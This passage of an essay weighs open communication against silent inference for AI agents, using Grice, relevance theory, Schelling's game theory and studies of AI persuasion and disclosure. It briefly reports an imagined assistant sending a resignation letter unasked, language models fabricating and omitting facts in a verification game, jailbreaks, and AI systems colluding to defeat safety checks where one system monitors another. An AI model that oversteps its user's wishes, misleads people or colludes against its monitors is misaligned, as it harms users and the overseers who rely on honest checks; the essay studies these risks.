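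Grice also compared a photograph with a drawing. A husband who sees a photograph of another man being too familiar with his wife will become suspicious, whether someone shows it to him or he finds it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will not persuade him of anything unless he realises that the person who drew it is trying to tell him something.

On Grice's account, a speaker means something when she intends to produce an effect in her hearer by getting him to recognise that intention. Grice added that this recognition must give the hearer a reason to respond. If a man blushed automatically whenever he recognised that a certain grunt was supposed to make him blush, the grunt would not mean anything. The hearer's freedom to refuse belief, which matters so much to the case for open communication, is therefore part of what Grice takes communication to be. But so is theory of mind, because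 the hearer can't understand the message without attributing an intention to the speaker.

The linguist Deirdre Wilson and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber built a theory of comprehension on this idea. In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber (2004) distinguish two intentions. The informative intention is to inform an audience of something, and the communicative intention is to inform the audience of that informative intention. A guest who quietly leaves her empty glass where her host will see it has only an informative intention. If she waves it at him, she also has a communicative one. He can then conclude that she would like another drink, whereas the glass on the table suggests only that she might.

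In *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading*, Sperber and Wilson argue that the literal meaning of a sentence is only a piece of evidence about what the speaker means, and the hearer has to infer the rest. Some communication needs no mind-reading. They mention the dance of the honeybee, which is a pure code for the direction and distance of nectar. Human sentences leave much more open. Even "now" can mean this second or this year. If a teacher asks a student whether he has handed in his essay and he replies, "I've had a lot to do recently," she needs more than knowledge of the language to infer that the answer is probably no.

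### Three faces and one word

The rational speech act model quantifies this inference. In the model, the speaker chooses her words to suit a listener, and the listener reasons backwards from those words to what she had in mind.

Suppose a woman is thinking of one of three faces, and a man has to guess which. One face is plain, one has only glasses, and one has a hat and glasses. She can say only "glasses" or "hat". He considers all three faces equally likely before she says "glasses".

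A literal listener, who considers only whether the word is true, rules out the plain face. He can't choose between the other two, so he gives each a probability of 1/2.

A better listener considers why she chose that word. In a simple version of the model, she chooses each word in proportion to how often it would lead a literal listener to the right face. If she means the face with only glasses, "glasses" is the only true word available, so she says it with probability 1. If she means the face with both, "hat" would lead a literal listener to the right face every time and "glasses" only half the time, so she says "glasses" with probability ½ ÷ (1 + ½), or 1/3. Since the faces were equally likely to begin with, the listener's probability for the face with only glasses is now 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 3/4.

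The move from 1/2 to 3/4 comes entirely from his model of the speaker, and a different model would give a different answer.

| What the listener believes about the speaker | Chance that she says "glasses" for the face with both | His probability for glasses only |
|---|---|---|
| She can't see the hat | 1 | 1/2 |
| She picks a true word at random | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| She chooses words in proportion to how well they work | 1/3 | 3/4 |
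| She always picks the word that works best | 0 | 1 |

To know whether the top row applies, the listener has to keep track of what the speaker can see. If he wrongly assumes that she always picks the best word when she is choosing at random, he will be certain of his guess and wrong a third of the time. The speaker doesn't observe any of this reasoning, but she expects him to do it and wants him to get it right.

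### Judging sincerity, finding the question and doing without a channel

Wilson and Sperber distinguish understanding a speaker from trusting her. The hearer has understood once he recognises what she wants him to think, and whether he then believes it depends on how far he trusts her.

In the example of the biased financial adviser, the client's best investment depends on that judgement. When she says "high", he should invest 11/15 of his savings if her bias is 1/20 but only 13/20 if it is 1/10, so he must estimate her bias to make the best use of her answer. He could ask what commission she earns, but then he would have to judge that answer as well. At some point he needs evidence other than her word, such as a contract or her record with other clients. Dafoe and colleagues accept the general point that an agent learning to communicate where interests partly conflict must learn to tell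 honest messages from deceptive ones.

Asking a useful question also requires some idea of the possible answers. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, considers a user who types "Help me file my tax return". The user may want to find a tax adviser, complete the form or learn how filing works, and Street hopes that a language model could infer which. An assistant that asks instead must still have thought of these three possibilities, or it may pick one without noticing the others. Mirsky and colleagues' program likewise needed a list of possible plans before it could ask about one.

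The same assistant has to recognise when its interpretation might be wrong. Street imagines an assistant that takes a user's complaints about a boss as a wish to resign, and sends the resignation letter. Checking with the user would have prevented this, but the assistant would have checked only if it doubted its first interpretation.

Street's other proposed benefits also arise in conversation. A model could fit an explanation to what the user already knows, or suggest a more conciliatory comment to someone writing a document with others. In a negotiation, it could help find the right moment to raise a contentious point. When someone asks for advice about a friend who left them off an invitation list, it could consider whether the friend did so on purpose. If models can do these things well, theory of mind improves open communication, which is a reason to develop it and not just tolerate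 it. However, Street presents these benefits mostly as possibilities that depend on accurate inferences, and calls for experiments to test how far models already adapt to their users' states of mind.

Sometimes agents can't ask each other what they intend to do. A driver, for example, can't question every pedestrian about to step off the kerb. Even when two sides can communicate, their messages may be too slow. Dafoe and colleagues note that diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that Washington and Moscow later installed a hotline. Until a message arrives, each side has to judge the other by its actions.

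A fast channel is little use if the speaker has a reason to lie. Dafoe and colleagues point out that agents may then need costly signals, which are actions that reveal information because they are too hard to fake. Their standard example is a student who earns a good grade in an arduous course. Employers infer the student's ability from the grade rather than from anything the student claims, although the student is happy for them to infer it.

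### Reading a message and reading a person

Someone who favours open communication can accept all these dependencies and still object that "inference" covers two different activities. A hearer interpreting a message works out an intention that the speaker is displaying, while an observer profiling the speaker tries to uncover something she has not chosen to show.

Sperber and Wilson illustrate the difference with a yawn. If Mary yawns because she is tired, Peter can infer her tiredness from the yawn, which is a symptom. If she openly fakes a yawn, he gets no direct evidence that she is tired, but he can see that she wants him to think so. He can learn something from the fake yawn only because she helps him.

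Sperber and Wilson also make the strongest argument that the skills are separate. They used to treat comprehension as general mind-reading applied to speech, but now think it has its own module, a mental mechanism specialised for one task. A common way to infer someone's intention is to ask what desirable effect she could have expected from her action. This works badly for speech, because the effect a speaker wants is for the hearer to recognise her intention, so he would need to know roughly what she meant before he started. He can't go through all the possibilities either, since people can say far more things than they can do. Two-year-olds also communicate even though they fail standard tests of whether they understand that others can hold false beliefs.

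On this theory, hearers instead consider interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first that makes the remark worth their attention. This short cut is sensible because a speaker normally wants her hearer to understand, and so has reason to make the right interpretation the easiest to find. A burglar does not try to make his actions easy for a detective to interpret, so a program that had only this short cut might be good at conversation but bad at profiling.

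Some software needs even less inference. Dafoe and colleagues mention e-commerce programs that trade through fixed protocols. If both programs use the same format for a price, neither has to infer what the other's price means. But such protocols work only in the domains people designed them for, and a program that interprets an offer correctly may still have to predict whether the seller will deliver.

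Evidence from people gives less support to the idea that comprehension is separate from general mind-reading. Sperber and Wilson report that autism impairs both general mind-reading and non-verbal communication. Children's word learning and their ability to tell what a speaker is referring to both correlate with their performance on false-belief tests. Understanding irony correlates with the ability to reason about what one person thinks another thinks. These links could arise if comprehension is a specialised module that evolved out of general mind-reading, as Sperber and Wilson believe. But the correlations don't show that someone could acquire the comprehension skill without general mind-reading.

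*Beyond meaningNN and ostension*, whose title borrows Grice's abbreviation for non-natural meaning, argues that the inference people use to interpret speech also works on behaviour that nobody intended as communication. Wilson and Sperber's treatment of silence suggests the same. If someone doesn't answer a question that she clearly could answer, the person who asked can conclude that she is unwilling, even if she just hopes he'll drop the subject. If she keeps silent pointedly, she also intends him to notice, but he could have worked out that she was unwilling without that intention.

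The calculation with the faces also has this double use. It is a way to infer why a speaker said one thing when she could have said another. When the candidate says "family commitments" instead of "a baby", a listener who is good at this may work out exactly what she was trying to leave vague. Designers could restrict how a system uses such conclusions, but it is hard to see how they could train it to draw only the ones that speakers welcome.

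### How much mind-reading does early communication need?

If young children and apes communicate without being able to reason about beliefs, then at least some communication does not require a full theory of mind.

On the usual reading of Grice, communication demands a lot of reasoning about mental states. Suppose a woman points at the ground to tell a man that they could dig there for tubers, the edible roots of some plants. To understand her, he must grasp that she *intends* him to *believe* that she *intends* him to *believe* that there are tubers. Moore's *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development* cites experiments in which six-year-olds could reason about beliefs about beliefs but five-year-olds could not. Ten- and eleven-year-olds did only slightly better than chance with three such layers and no better than chance with four, yet much younger children communicate well.

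Sperber answers that humans have an innate capacity for nested thoughts of this kind. Moore objects that this just assumes evolution solved the problem and doesn't explain how. He thinks the problem is easier than it looks.

The person who has found the tubers needs a digging stick, which her companion is holding some distance away. If she only points at the ground, he may not be looking, and if she only shouts, he may not know what she wants. But if she catches his attention and then points, he will usually realise both that she wants something from him and what it is. Moore calls catching his attention an act of address, and the point a sign. The companion can interpret them one at a time, understanding first that she wants him to attend to her gesture, and then that she wants him to look at the ground. Neither thought is about a belief, and he never has to keep four layers in mind.

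To do this, he must see others as having goals and keep track of what they have and haven't seen. There is good evidence that chimpanzees can do both. Low-ranking chimpanzees prefer food that a dominant chimpanzee hasn't seen, and chimpanzees can learn to use a tool by watching someone try and fail. Orang-utans and bonobos have pointed out a hidden tool's location to an experimenter who needed it to feed them.

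Scott-Phillips, who works on the evolution of language, replies that a gesture has meaning only if it is intentional and the intention is overt. Scott-Phillips argues that nobody has yet shown meaning by that standard in the communication of any other species, while Moore argues the opposite. *Are Non-Human Primates Gricean?* argues that Moore's minimal model is conceptually unstable and can't occupy the middle ground between human communication and simpler animal signals. Scott-Phillips and Heintz (2023) accept that great apes notice whether an audience is paying attention and try again when an interaction fails, but conclude that only humans became "language ready".

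If Moore is right, a warehouse robot could get a worker's attention and point at a fallen box without any model of what the worker believes. But Moore's simplest communicators may have little to say beyond "Groom me!" or "Fight!". He also accepts that speakers who try to change someone's beliefs, as deceivers do, may need the concept of belief. An agent that negotiates a contract or gives medical advice needs to convey much more than the robot does.

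Moore's larger aim also makes it less likely that communication and advanced mind-reading will stay separate, even if they start out separate. He wants to show that communication can help create advanced mind-reading by allowing children to acquire language and, through it, a concept of belief. If his critics are right, human-style communication needs advanced mind-reading from the start. Neither view gives a developer much reason to expect fluent conversation without theory of mind, though a machine need not develop as a child does.

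### Whether language models learn one skill from the other

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next piece of a text. This training doesn't explicitly aim at theory of mind, but the models acquire something like it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews a study by Michal Kosinski that used 40 false-belief tasks, newly written so that models could not have memorised them. The research assistant who wrote them didn't know the hypothesis. GPT-4 solved about as many of the tasks as six-year-old children do.

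Such results may overstate what the models understand. In one standard task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and falsely believes that it contains chocolate. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, and found that GPT-3.5 got many variations of this kind wrong. Pi and colleagues later traced many of these errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the physical world. Many of the errors disappeared when they spelled out what a transparent bag implies. All these models are now several generations old, so the results are better evidence of how the ability can arise than of how good current systems are.

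These studies are not direct evidence about transfer between language and silent inference, because they tested finished models and did not train a model in one skill to see whether the other improved. The training text is also full of stories, gossip and court reports, which describe what people did and why. A model that learns from it may be getting practice at reading behaviour as well as at using language, so its skill at silent inference may not come from learning to use language.

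Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a model to ask and answer questions with a partner, and another copy to predict what people will do from records of what they did. They would then test both copies on both tasks. If the copy trained in conversation also became much better at predicting people who never spoke to it, favouring open communication would do little to hold back silent inference. If only one kind of training improved the other skill, the order of research would still matter.

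### A reason not to choose

If the skills can't be separated, perhaps researchers should advance both instead of trying to choose between them. The main support for this position is Dafoe and colleagues' *Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial*, which holds that large and widely shared increases in cooperative competence tend to make people better off overall. They offer it as a baseline and don't apply it to asking and inferring. They also ask whether some capabilities favour cooperation over coercion, so refusing to choose at all goes further than they do.

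Their first argument is that better cooperation, by definition, benefits those who cooperate. Harm to people left out is a second-order effect, and when the gains are widespread, the direct benefits will plausibly outweigh it. Their second argument, from chess training, is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They extend this argument even to destructive skills, because countries with nuclear weapons have been much more careful about attacking each other. Cooperative skill also tends to spread, since agents benefit from having partners who cooperate well.

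For example, suppose two traders earn a joint profit of 12 and divide it in proportion to their bargaining skill. With equal skill, they get 6 each. If training doubles the bargaining skill of both, they still get 6 each, because the gains cancel out. But if the training also makes them better at spotting good deals, and their joint profit rises by a quarter to 15, each gets 7.5. The increase comes entirely from this cooperative gain.

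The result changes if only one of them trains. If the joint profit still rises to 15 but she now has three times his skill, she gets 11.25 and he gets 3.75, down from 6. In general, if the joint profit grows by a factor g and she becomes r times as skilled as he is, his payoff changes from 6 to 12g/(1 + r), so he gains only if r is less than 2g − 1. When the profit grows by a quarter, he loses if her skill is more than one and a half times his. A different rule for dividing the profit would change this threshold, but a large enough skill gap can still leave the weaker trader worse off while the total grows.

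Street gives reasons to expect such gaps. Some people may lack access to capable assistants for personal, financial or political reasons, and those who have them may be online scammers or governments in diplomatic talks. Street also cites simulations by de Weerd and colleagues in which agents scored higher in a negotiation game the more layers of "I think that you think" they could reason through, up to five. Most people also reach their limit at about five. A system that could go further might be able to follow the reasoning of people who could not follow its own.

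Dafoe and colleagues' third argument is historical. Single cells combined into larger organisms, tribes into cities and cities into states, and the larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. But Dafoe and colleagues also suggest that competition between groups plausibly drove these transitions, so the transitions don't show what cooperative skill achieves alone. A large state's success also doesn't mean that everyone inside it was better off.

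Chess is also a poor comparison for silent inference. Chess players use the same skills against each other, on a board both can see. A recruiter reads hundreds of candidates, while each candidate sees very little of the recruiter. Even if both become equally good at inferring from traces, the recruiter gains more because he has far more traces to read.

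## The case that open communication is just as easily misused

A recruiter who guesses that a candidate is hiding an illness can reject her without mentioning it. A blackmailer who guesses the same thing has to tell the candidate what he knows before she will pay for his silence. Some of the worst uses of understanding others therefore require a communication channel, and better channels may help blackmailers as well as friends. On this view, favouring open communication replaces one danger with another without reducing the overall risk.

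### Threats have to arrive

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) explains how threats work. In his sense, someone who makes a threat says that, unless the other party complies, he will do something he would rather not do. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is only giving a warning, since he would want to call them anyway. A threat works only if the target hears it and believes the threatener has committed himself to carrying it out. A kidnapper who can't reach the family, for example, can't expect a ransom. Schelling suggests, while admitting that it may be impractical, that a law confining the victim's friends and relatives at once might make kidnapping unprofitable.

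One of his games shows how much a threatener gains from the channel. In a version about a protection racket, a shopkeeper moves first and either keeps her money or pays. The racketeer then either leaves the shop alone or wrecks it, and wrecking it harms him too. The table lists the racketeer's payoff first.

| | Shopkeeper keeps her money | Shopkeeper pays |
|---|---|---|
| Racketeer leaves the shop alone | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
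| Racketeer wrecks the shop | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the racketeer can't commit himself to a threat, the shopkeeper keeps her money. Once she has refused to pay, he gets 1 for leaving the shop alone and 0 for wrecking it, so he leaves it alone and she gets 2. But suppose he can commit himself to wrecking the shop unless she pays, perhaps by staking his reputation with other racketeers, and he tells her so. She now gets 0 if she refuses and 1 if she pays, so she pays. He gets 2 without wrecking anything, which is one point more than he would get without the threat, and she gets one point less.

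If he knows he can't reach her, the commitment is useless to him. She wouldn't know about it, so she would keep her money, and he would have to wreck the shop for nothing. He therefore doesn't commit, and she gets 2 again.

Being hard to reach helps her much less than being unreachable. Suppose his message arrives with probability q, and he has to commit himself before he knows whether it has. He gets 2 if it arrives and 0 if it doesn't, so the threat earns him 2q on average, compared with 1 for doing nothing. He will therefore threaten her whenever q is above one half, and she will average q. If she always answers the phone, she gets 1. If she answers six times in ten, he still threatens her and she averages only 0.6. He gives up only when she answers less than half the time, and her payoff then rises to 2.

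Schelling points out that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good, because the threatener has already committed himself by then. The target has to be unreachable beforehand, and the threatener has to know it. For the same reason, Schelling recommends that soldiers facing a riot look impassive, so the crowd can see that its threats aren't getting through.

Hanging up can even win a friendly argument. Schelling notes that when a couple disagree on the phone about where to have dinner, the wife wins if she says where she is going and ends the call. Her husband can't reply, so he has to join her or eat alone.

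A defender of open communication can answer that talk alone did the shopkeeper no harm. Without the commitment, the racketeer's threat is not credible, and she can ignore it because she knows that he would rather leave the shop alone. This is true, but silent inference doesn't extort anything by itself either. It can help someone cheat or steal, because neither requires the victim to know anything. War Room's *How Much for the Pen*, a discussion at the US Army War College, uses communication to distinguish coercion from brute force, since nobody can coerce an enemy who doesn't know what he is supposed to do.

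Openness can also give someone the knowledge he needs to make a threat. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo, the acting ruler, plans to execute a prisoner. The prisoner's sister pleads for his life, and Angelo offers her a dishonourable bargain. When she refuses, he threatens to have her brother tortured. Schelling observes that Angelo had no reason to torture anyone until she appeared. By pleading, she showed him what she cared about and gave him somebody to threaten. An agent that openly states its preferences runs the same risk with an unscrupulous listener.

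Being able to prove things can make people even more vulnerable. Schelling describes the secret ballot as a device that stops voters from proving how they voted. If a voter could keep a copy of her ballot, a thug could demand to see it and punish her for the wrong choice. Because secrecy is compulsory, he can't tell whether she obeyed, so threatening her is pointless. A channel that let AI agents prove their claims would help honest partners trust each other, but it would also help an extortionist confirm that his victim had complied.

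### Being believed and spotting lies

Dafoe and colleagues see a similar problem in the skills that honest conversation requires. To cooperate when interests partly conflict, an agent has to learn to spot lies and to get others to believe what it says, and both skills are useful for coercion. A racketeer profits only if the shopkeeper believes his threats, and if he is good at spotting lies, he can tell whether she really has no money. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course extends the point to essentially every capability that gives an agent influence over others. It warns that a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, would be much more dangerous if it were also good at influencing people.

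These skills also help victims, since a shopkeeper who can spot a bluff doesn't have to pay a bluffer. If both sides improve equally, the gains might cancel out, as Dafoe and colleagues expect of coercive skills in general. But lie detection doesn't protect against a racketeer who really has committed himself to carrying out his threat, because he is telling the truth.

Understanding threats can then leave the target worse off. Schelling thinks the target's best defence may be genuine ignorance, obstinacy or disbelief, provided the threatener knows about it in time. In the game above, a shopkeeper known to be unable to understand threats gets 2, while one who understands them perfectly gets 1. So even the ability to understand messages, which open communication requires, fails the payoff test for cooperation bias in this game.

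### What a conversation can do to an opinion

Persuasion is milder than coercion and easier to measure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted, typically for about 14 minutes, with a partner who tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. The partner was either a person or one of several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and participants weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

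The best human persuaders in each group, except the ordinary people, could win £1,000. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Later, 43 of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
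|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points. The improvement after coaching was small and could have been due to chance. Among participants who had initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

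In the fourth experiment, participants had a conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6p over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3p.

The AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to have come from how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor.

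These are large effects for a short chat, but they faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so people who never agreed to such a conversation might react differently.

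The study shows that an AI can influence people a good deal through open communication, but it doesn't show that this influence harmed them. Someone who changes her mind about a policy after hearing relevant facts may be better off. The experiments also didn't compare conversation with silent inference, so they can't show which is more dangerous.

Hackenburg and colleagues give a reason to doubt that gains in persuasive skill will cancel out. Even if access to the same AI left rival campaigns evenly matched, the AI's developer would have power over both, because the developer can decide which positions the AI will argue for.

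### Who can ignore a message?

Participants could ignore what they read and could end the conversation after the second exchange. But this only helps listeners who can tell helpful messages from misleading ones, and the participants apparently couldn't. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

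A listener who can't tell good messages from bad can still ignore them all, but he may lose a lot by doing so, just as the client would by ignoring his slightly biased financial adviser. Whether he should stop listening depends on how often the speaker is wrong. If he gains 1 by acting on a true claim and loses 3 by acting on a false one, he should stop once more than a quarter of the claims are false. If his suspicions don't track the real share of false claims, he can't apply this rule, and will sometimes trust a liar and dismiss an honest speaker.

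Telling people that a machine wrote the message may not help. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

A person can hang up, but a language model calculates its next words from all the text in its context, the material it is currently processing. It could still learn to give some messages no weight. The small networks in Jaques and colleagues' video games had an incentive to learn this, because they could lose apples by reacting to a useless symbol. A deployed language model may get no such correction unless its developers provide it.

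Jailbreaks, which are texts written to make a model drop its safeguards, show that models sometimes act on words they should disregard. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) warns that such attacks on other AI systems could make coercion easier, more widespread and harder to detect. But jailbreaks are extreme cases, and don't show how well a model resists ordinary pleading or bluster. Researchers can test this by sending the model messages with no useful content and checking whether its choices change. Developers can guarantee that untrusted messages don't sway an agent by keeping them out of its context, but then potential partners can't reach it either.

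### Harm to people outside the conversation

A conversation that benefits everyone in it can hurt people outside it. Hammond and colleagues describe collusion as secretive cooperation that harms others, such as an agreement between firms to keep prices high. The kind of announcement that helps a couple meet for the evening could also help two sellers settle on the same price. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, there is no clear technical distinction between cooperation and collusion, so developers may find it hard to teach agents one without the other.

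Schelling gives an example from a New York suburb, where some motorists carried cards that identified them to the police as members of a club. When the police stopped a member, he could show his card and pay a bribe, and the officer could accept the money, knowing that the member would keep quiet. The card created trust between the two, while other road users had to put up with bad driving.

The motorists could at least decide when to show their membership cards. Schelling notes that if the police could have recognised members by sight, they could have concentrated on stopping them and demanding money. Membership helped a motorist when he disclosed it, but would have hurt him if the police could have inferred it. This supports the case for openness as far as the motorists and the police are concerned, though it doesn't help other road users.

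Hammond and colleagues warn that collusion could also weaken AI safety, because several proposed methods use one system to check or challenge another and may fail if the systems secretly cooperate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports an experiment in which the potential for harmful collusion rose with the models' capability. The agents had only a limited range of actions. The result also concerns capability in general, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from better communication.

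Agents can also collude without talking. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted algorithms that set prices using data such as past prices, the weather and information about competitors. Hammond and colleagues cite research that found margins rose 28% in markets with two competitors. If the algorithms were colluding, they seem to have done it by watching the market. Dafoe and colleagues also mention concerns that pricing algorithms may collude without explicit communication. Stopping agents from talking therefore wouldn't protect customers, and it may be hard anyway, because machines can signal to each other in ways that don't resemble human conversation.

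### What a record is worth

Defenders of open communication can reply that a false statement leaves a record, which other people can check and punish. Hackenburg and colleagues show that this checking is feasible on a large scale. Their automated system picked out factual claims in the persuaders' messages and tested them with web searches. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The participants had little sense of who was misleading them, but someone with the transcripts could find out, as long as somebody keeps the transcripts and has a reason to check them.

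The evidence on punishment is thinner. Schelling argues that a penalty for lying can benefit the person who faces it by making her more believable. For example, a businesswoman can support a claim about her income with her tax return, which is better evidence because the law punishes tax fraud. But a penalty deters only those with something to lose. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argues that AI systems don't have reputational concerns as humans do, so the penalty might have to fall on the people who deploy them.

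Fact-checking also misses some kinds of misuse. A speaker can mislead by choosing which true facts to mention, or hint at something and later deny having said it. A genuine threat is a true statement about what the speaker will do, so fact-checking wouldn't catch it either.

A record can still help the victim of a threat, because she can take it to the police. Schelling estimates that an ordinary school leaver could destroy a hundred times the value he could produce in a year, and so might do better by extortion than by working. Schelling considers it fortunate that extortionists usually have to identify themselves and communicate openly.

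Silent inference usually leaves its target with no such evidence. A candidate rejected because of a recruiter's private guess has no message to show anyone. This reply is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning than on measurement, and silent inference can also leave evidence. In the German case, researchers detected higher margins without finding any messages, but they needed data from many petrol stations, which an individual customer doesn't have.

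Defenders can also argue that persuasion often works better when the speaker has silently inferred what the listener is like, so inference is partly to blame for the harm conversation can do. The evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found only small effects from personalisation. In the 2026 experiments, human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

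The argument is more convincing for extortion than for persuasion. Schelling points out that a kidnapper can't operate properly unless he can tell the rich from the poor in advance, and rich people have good reason not to tell him. Hammond and colleagues expect that someone could use AI surveillance to extract private information and then threaten to reveal it. Such an extortionist would use silent inference to find the victim and her secret, and communication to get the money. The victim may be able to block the message or take it to the police, but she usually can't do anything about the inference because she doesn't know about it until the message arrives.

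## The case for judging by consent and verification instead

An extortionist who infers a victim's secret and then writes to her has used both silent inference and open communication, and she agreed to neither. The household robot that learns by watching has its owner's consent, but the salesman who chats about holidays doesn't have his customer's. If these cases are a fair guide, the choice between communication and inference matters less than whether anyone can check the claims, and whether the person concerned understood what others would learn about her and agreed to it.

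Economists have studied how people verify claims for decades, and privacy researchers have begun to ask users of language models what they would consent to. Verification and consent can conflict, because making claims easier to check can leave people less free to keep quiet.

### What proof does to silence

Suppose a used car's quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely, and the buyer pays whatever he expects the car to be worth. The seller knows the quality and always wants a higher price. If she can only talk, she will say "4" whatever the quality, so the buyer ignores her and pays the average, 2.5. Now suppose every seller also has a free certificate of the car's quality from a garage, which she can show or withhold but can't forge.

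Sellers with cars of quality 3 and 4 show their certificates, because their cars are worth more than 2.5. The buyer then knows that a silent seller has a car of quality 1 or 2, and offers her 1.5. The seller with quality 2 won't accept that, so she shows her certificate too. Only the seller with quality 1 stays silent, so her silence reveals her car's quality as surely as the certificate would.

Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the result in 1981. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) states that the sender discloses all the evidence in equilibrium if the sender can prove any true claim. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) attributes the pressure to disclose to a "worst-case" inference, in which rational customers assume the worst of a firm that keeps quiet about its product.

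Although the seller and the buyer disagree completely about the price, the buyer learns everything from the certificates. Conflict therefore limits only claims that nobody can check, and verification lets communication work between parties who have no reason to trust each other.

The same example shows how verification can take away the freedom to refuse.

| Quality | Price if nobody can prove quality | Price if everybody can | Change |
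|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4 | +1.5 |

Nobody orders the seller with quality 2 to show her certificate, but she would be better off if certificates didn't exist. Job candidates could be in the same position with their medical records. Once the healthiest volunteer their records, an employer will think less of those who don't, so the next healthiest have to follow. Even when every disclosure is voluntary, many participants in an open exchange of proven facts may wish they could have avoided it.

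Forbidding the employer to ask wouldn't help much, since candidates could still volunteer their records. The rule would have to prevent him from seeing or using the records at all, as with the secret ballot. People might choose such a rule for themselves. The average price in the table is 2.5 with or without certificates, so a seller who dislikes risk and doesn't yet know what her car is worth would prefer a market without them. But accurate information also helps the buyer make decisions, such as whether the car is safe to drive.

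### When silence has an innocent explanation

People lose less by keeping quiet if the listener can't be sure why they are doing it. Suppose only half of the sellers at each quality level have a certificate, and those with a certificate for quality 3 or 4 show it. The silent sellers are the four kinds without a certificate and the two hiding a certificate for quality 1 or 2. These six groups are equally common, and their average quality is 13/6, or about 2.17. A seller with a certificate for quality 2 now does better by hiding it.

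*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* describes a common theme of later research, that unravelling fails when the buyer doesn't know how much evidence the seller has and the seller can't prove that she has none. The cost of disclosure can also prevent unravelling. If a certificate costs 0.6, a seller with quality 2 keeps only 1.4 after showing it, which is less than the 1.5 she gets if the buyer can't distinguish her from a seller with quality 1. Technology that gives everybody a cheap and complete record would remove both obstacles.

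In some dealings, a person with private information doesn't want the other side to know it exactly, even when it is favorable. An employer who learns the lowest wage a candidate would take can offer precisely that. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that in games of this sort, the person who can disclose may do as well as if she had designed the whole flow of information in advance. But in some equilibria she is worse off than if she had no evidence to disclose. Giving an agent the means to prove things about itself can therefore hurt it, and theory alone doesn't determine when it will.

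Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, tested language models in a game that mixes checkable and uncheckable claims. In one version, one model played a job applicant with 12 or 24 attributes, half of them checkable, and another played the screener, who had to estimate all the attributes and could pay for a few checks. Other versions involved insurance claims and used cars.

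Mahmud and colleagues had Grok 4.1 Fast send messages to GPT-5 mini and varied how much the receiver could check. When it could check nothing, the sender fabricated and exaggerated far more. When it could see the truth about anything the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped fabricating but left out unfavourable facts instead. Even so, the receiver's estimates were most accurate with full checking and least accurate with none. This result comes from only one pair of models, and newer ones may reason differently about what an omission means.

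Checking also has to gain an agent more than it spends. In the full tournament between five models, GPT-4.1 mini estimated the attributes about as accurately as the others in the smaller game, but it spent so much on checking that its average payoff as a receiver was negative. The models that persuaded best tended to be poor at receiving. This hints that developers could improve an agent's checking without making it a better manipulator, though five models are too few to establish that.

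A customer who can verify what an expert did may still have good reason not to hire one. Economists call car repairs a credence good because the customer can't tell which service he needed, even after paying for it. He may be able to verify which repair the mechanic did, but not whether it was the right one. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) simulated such markets with language models as experts and customers. When customers could verify the treatment, none of them approached an expert. Most experts had set prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable whatever the customer needed, and the customers expected to get too little treatment half the time.

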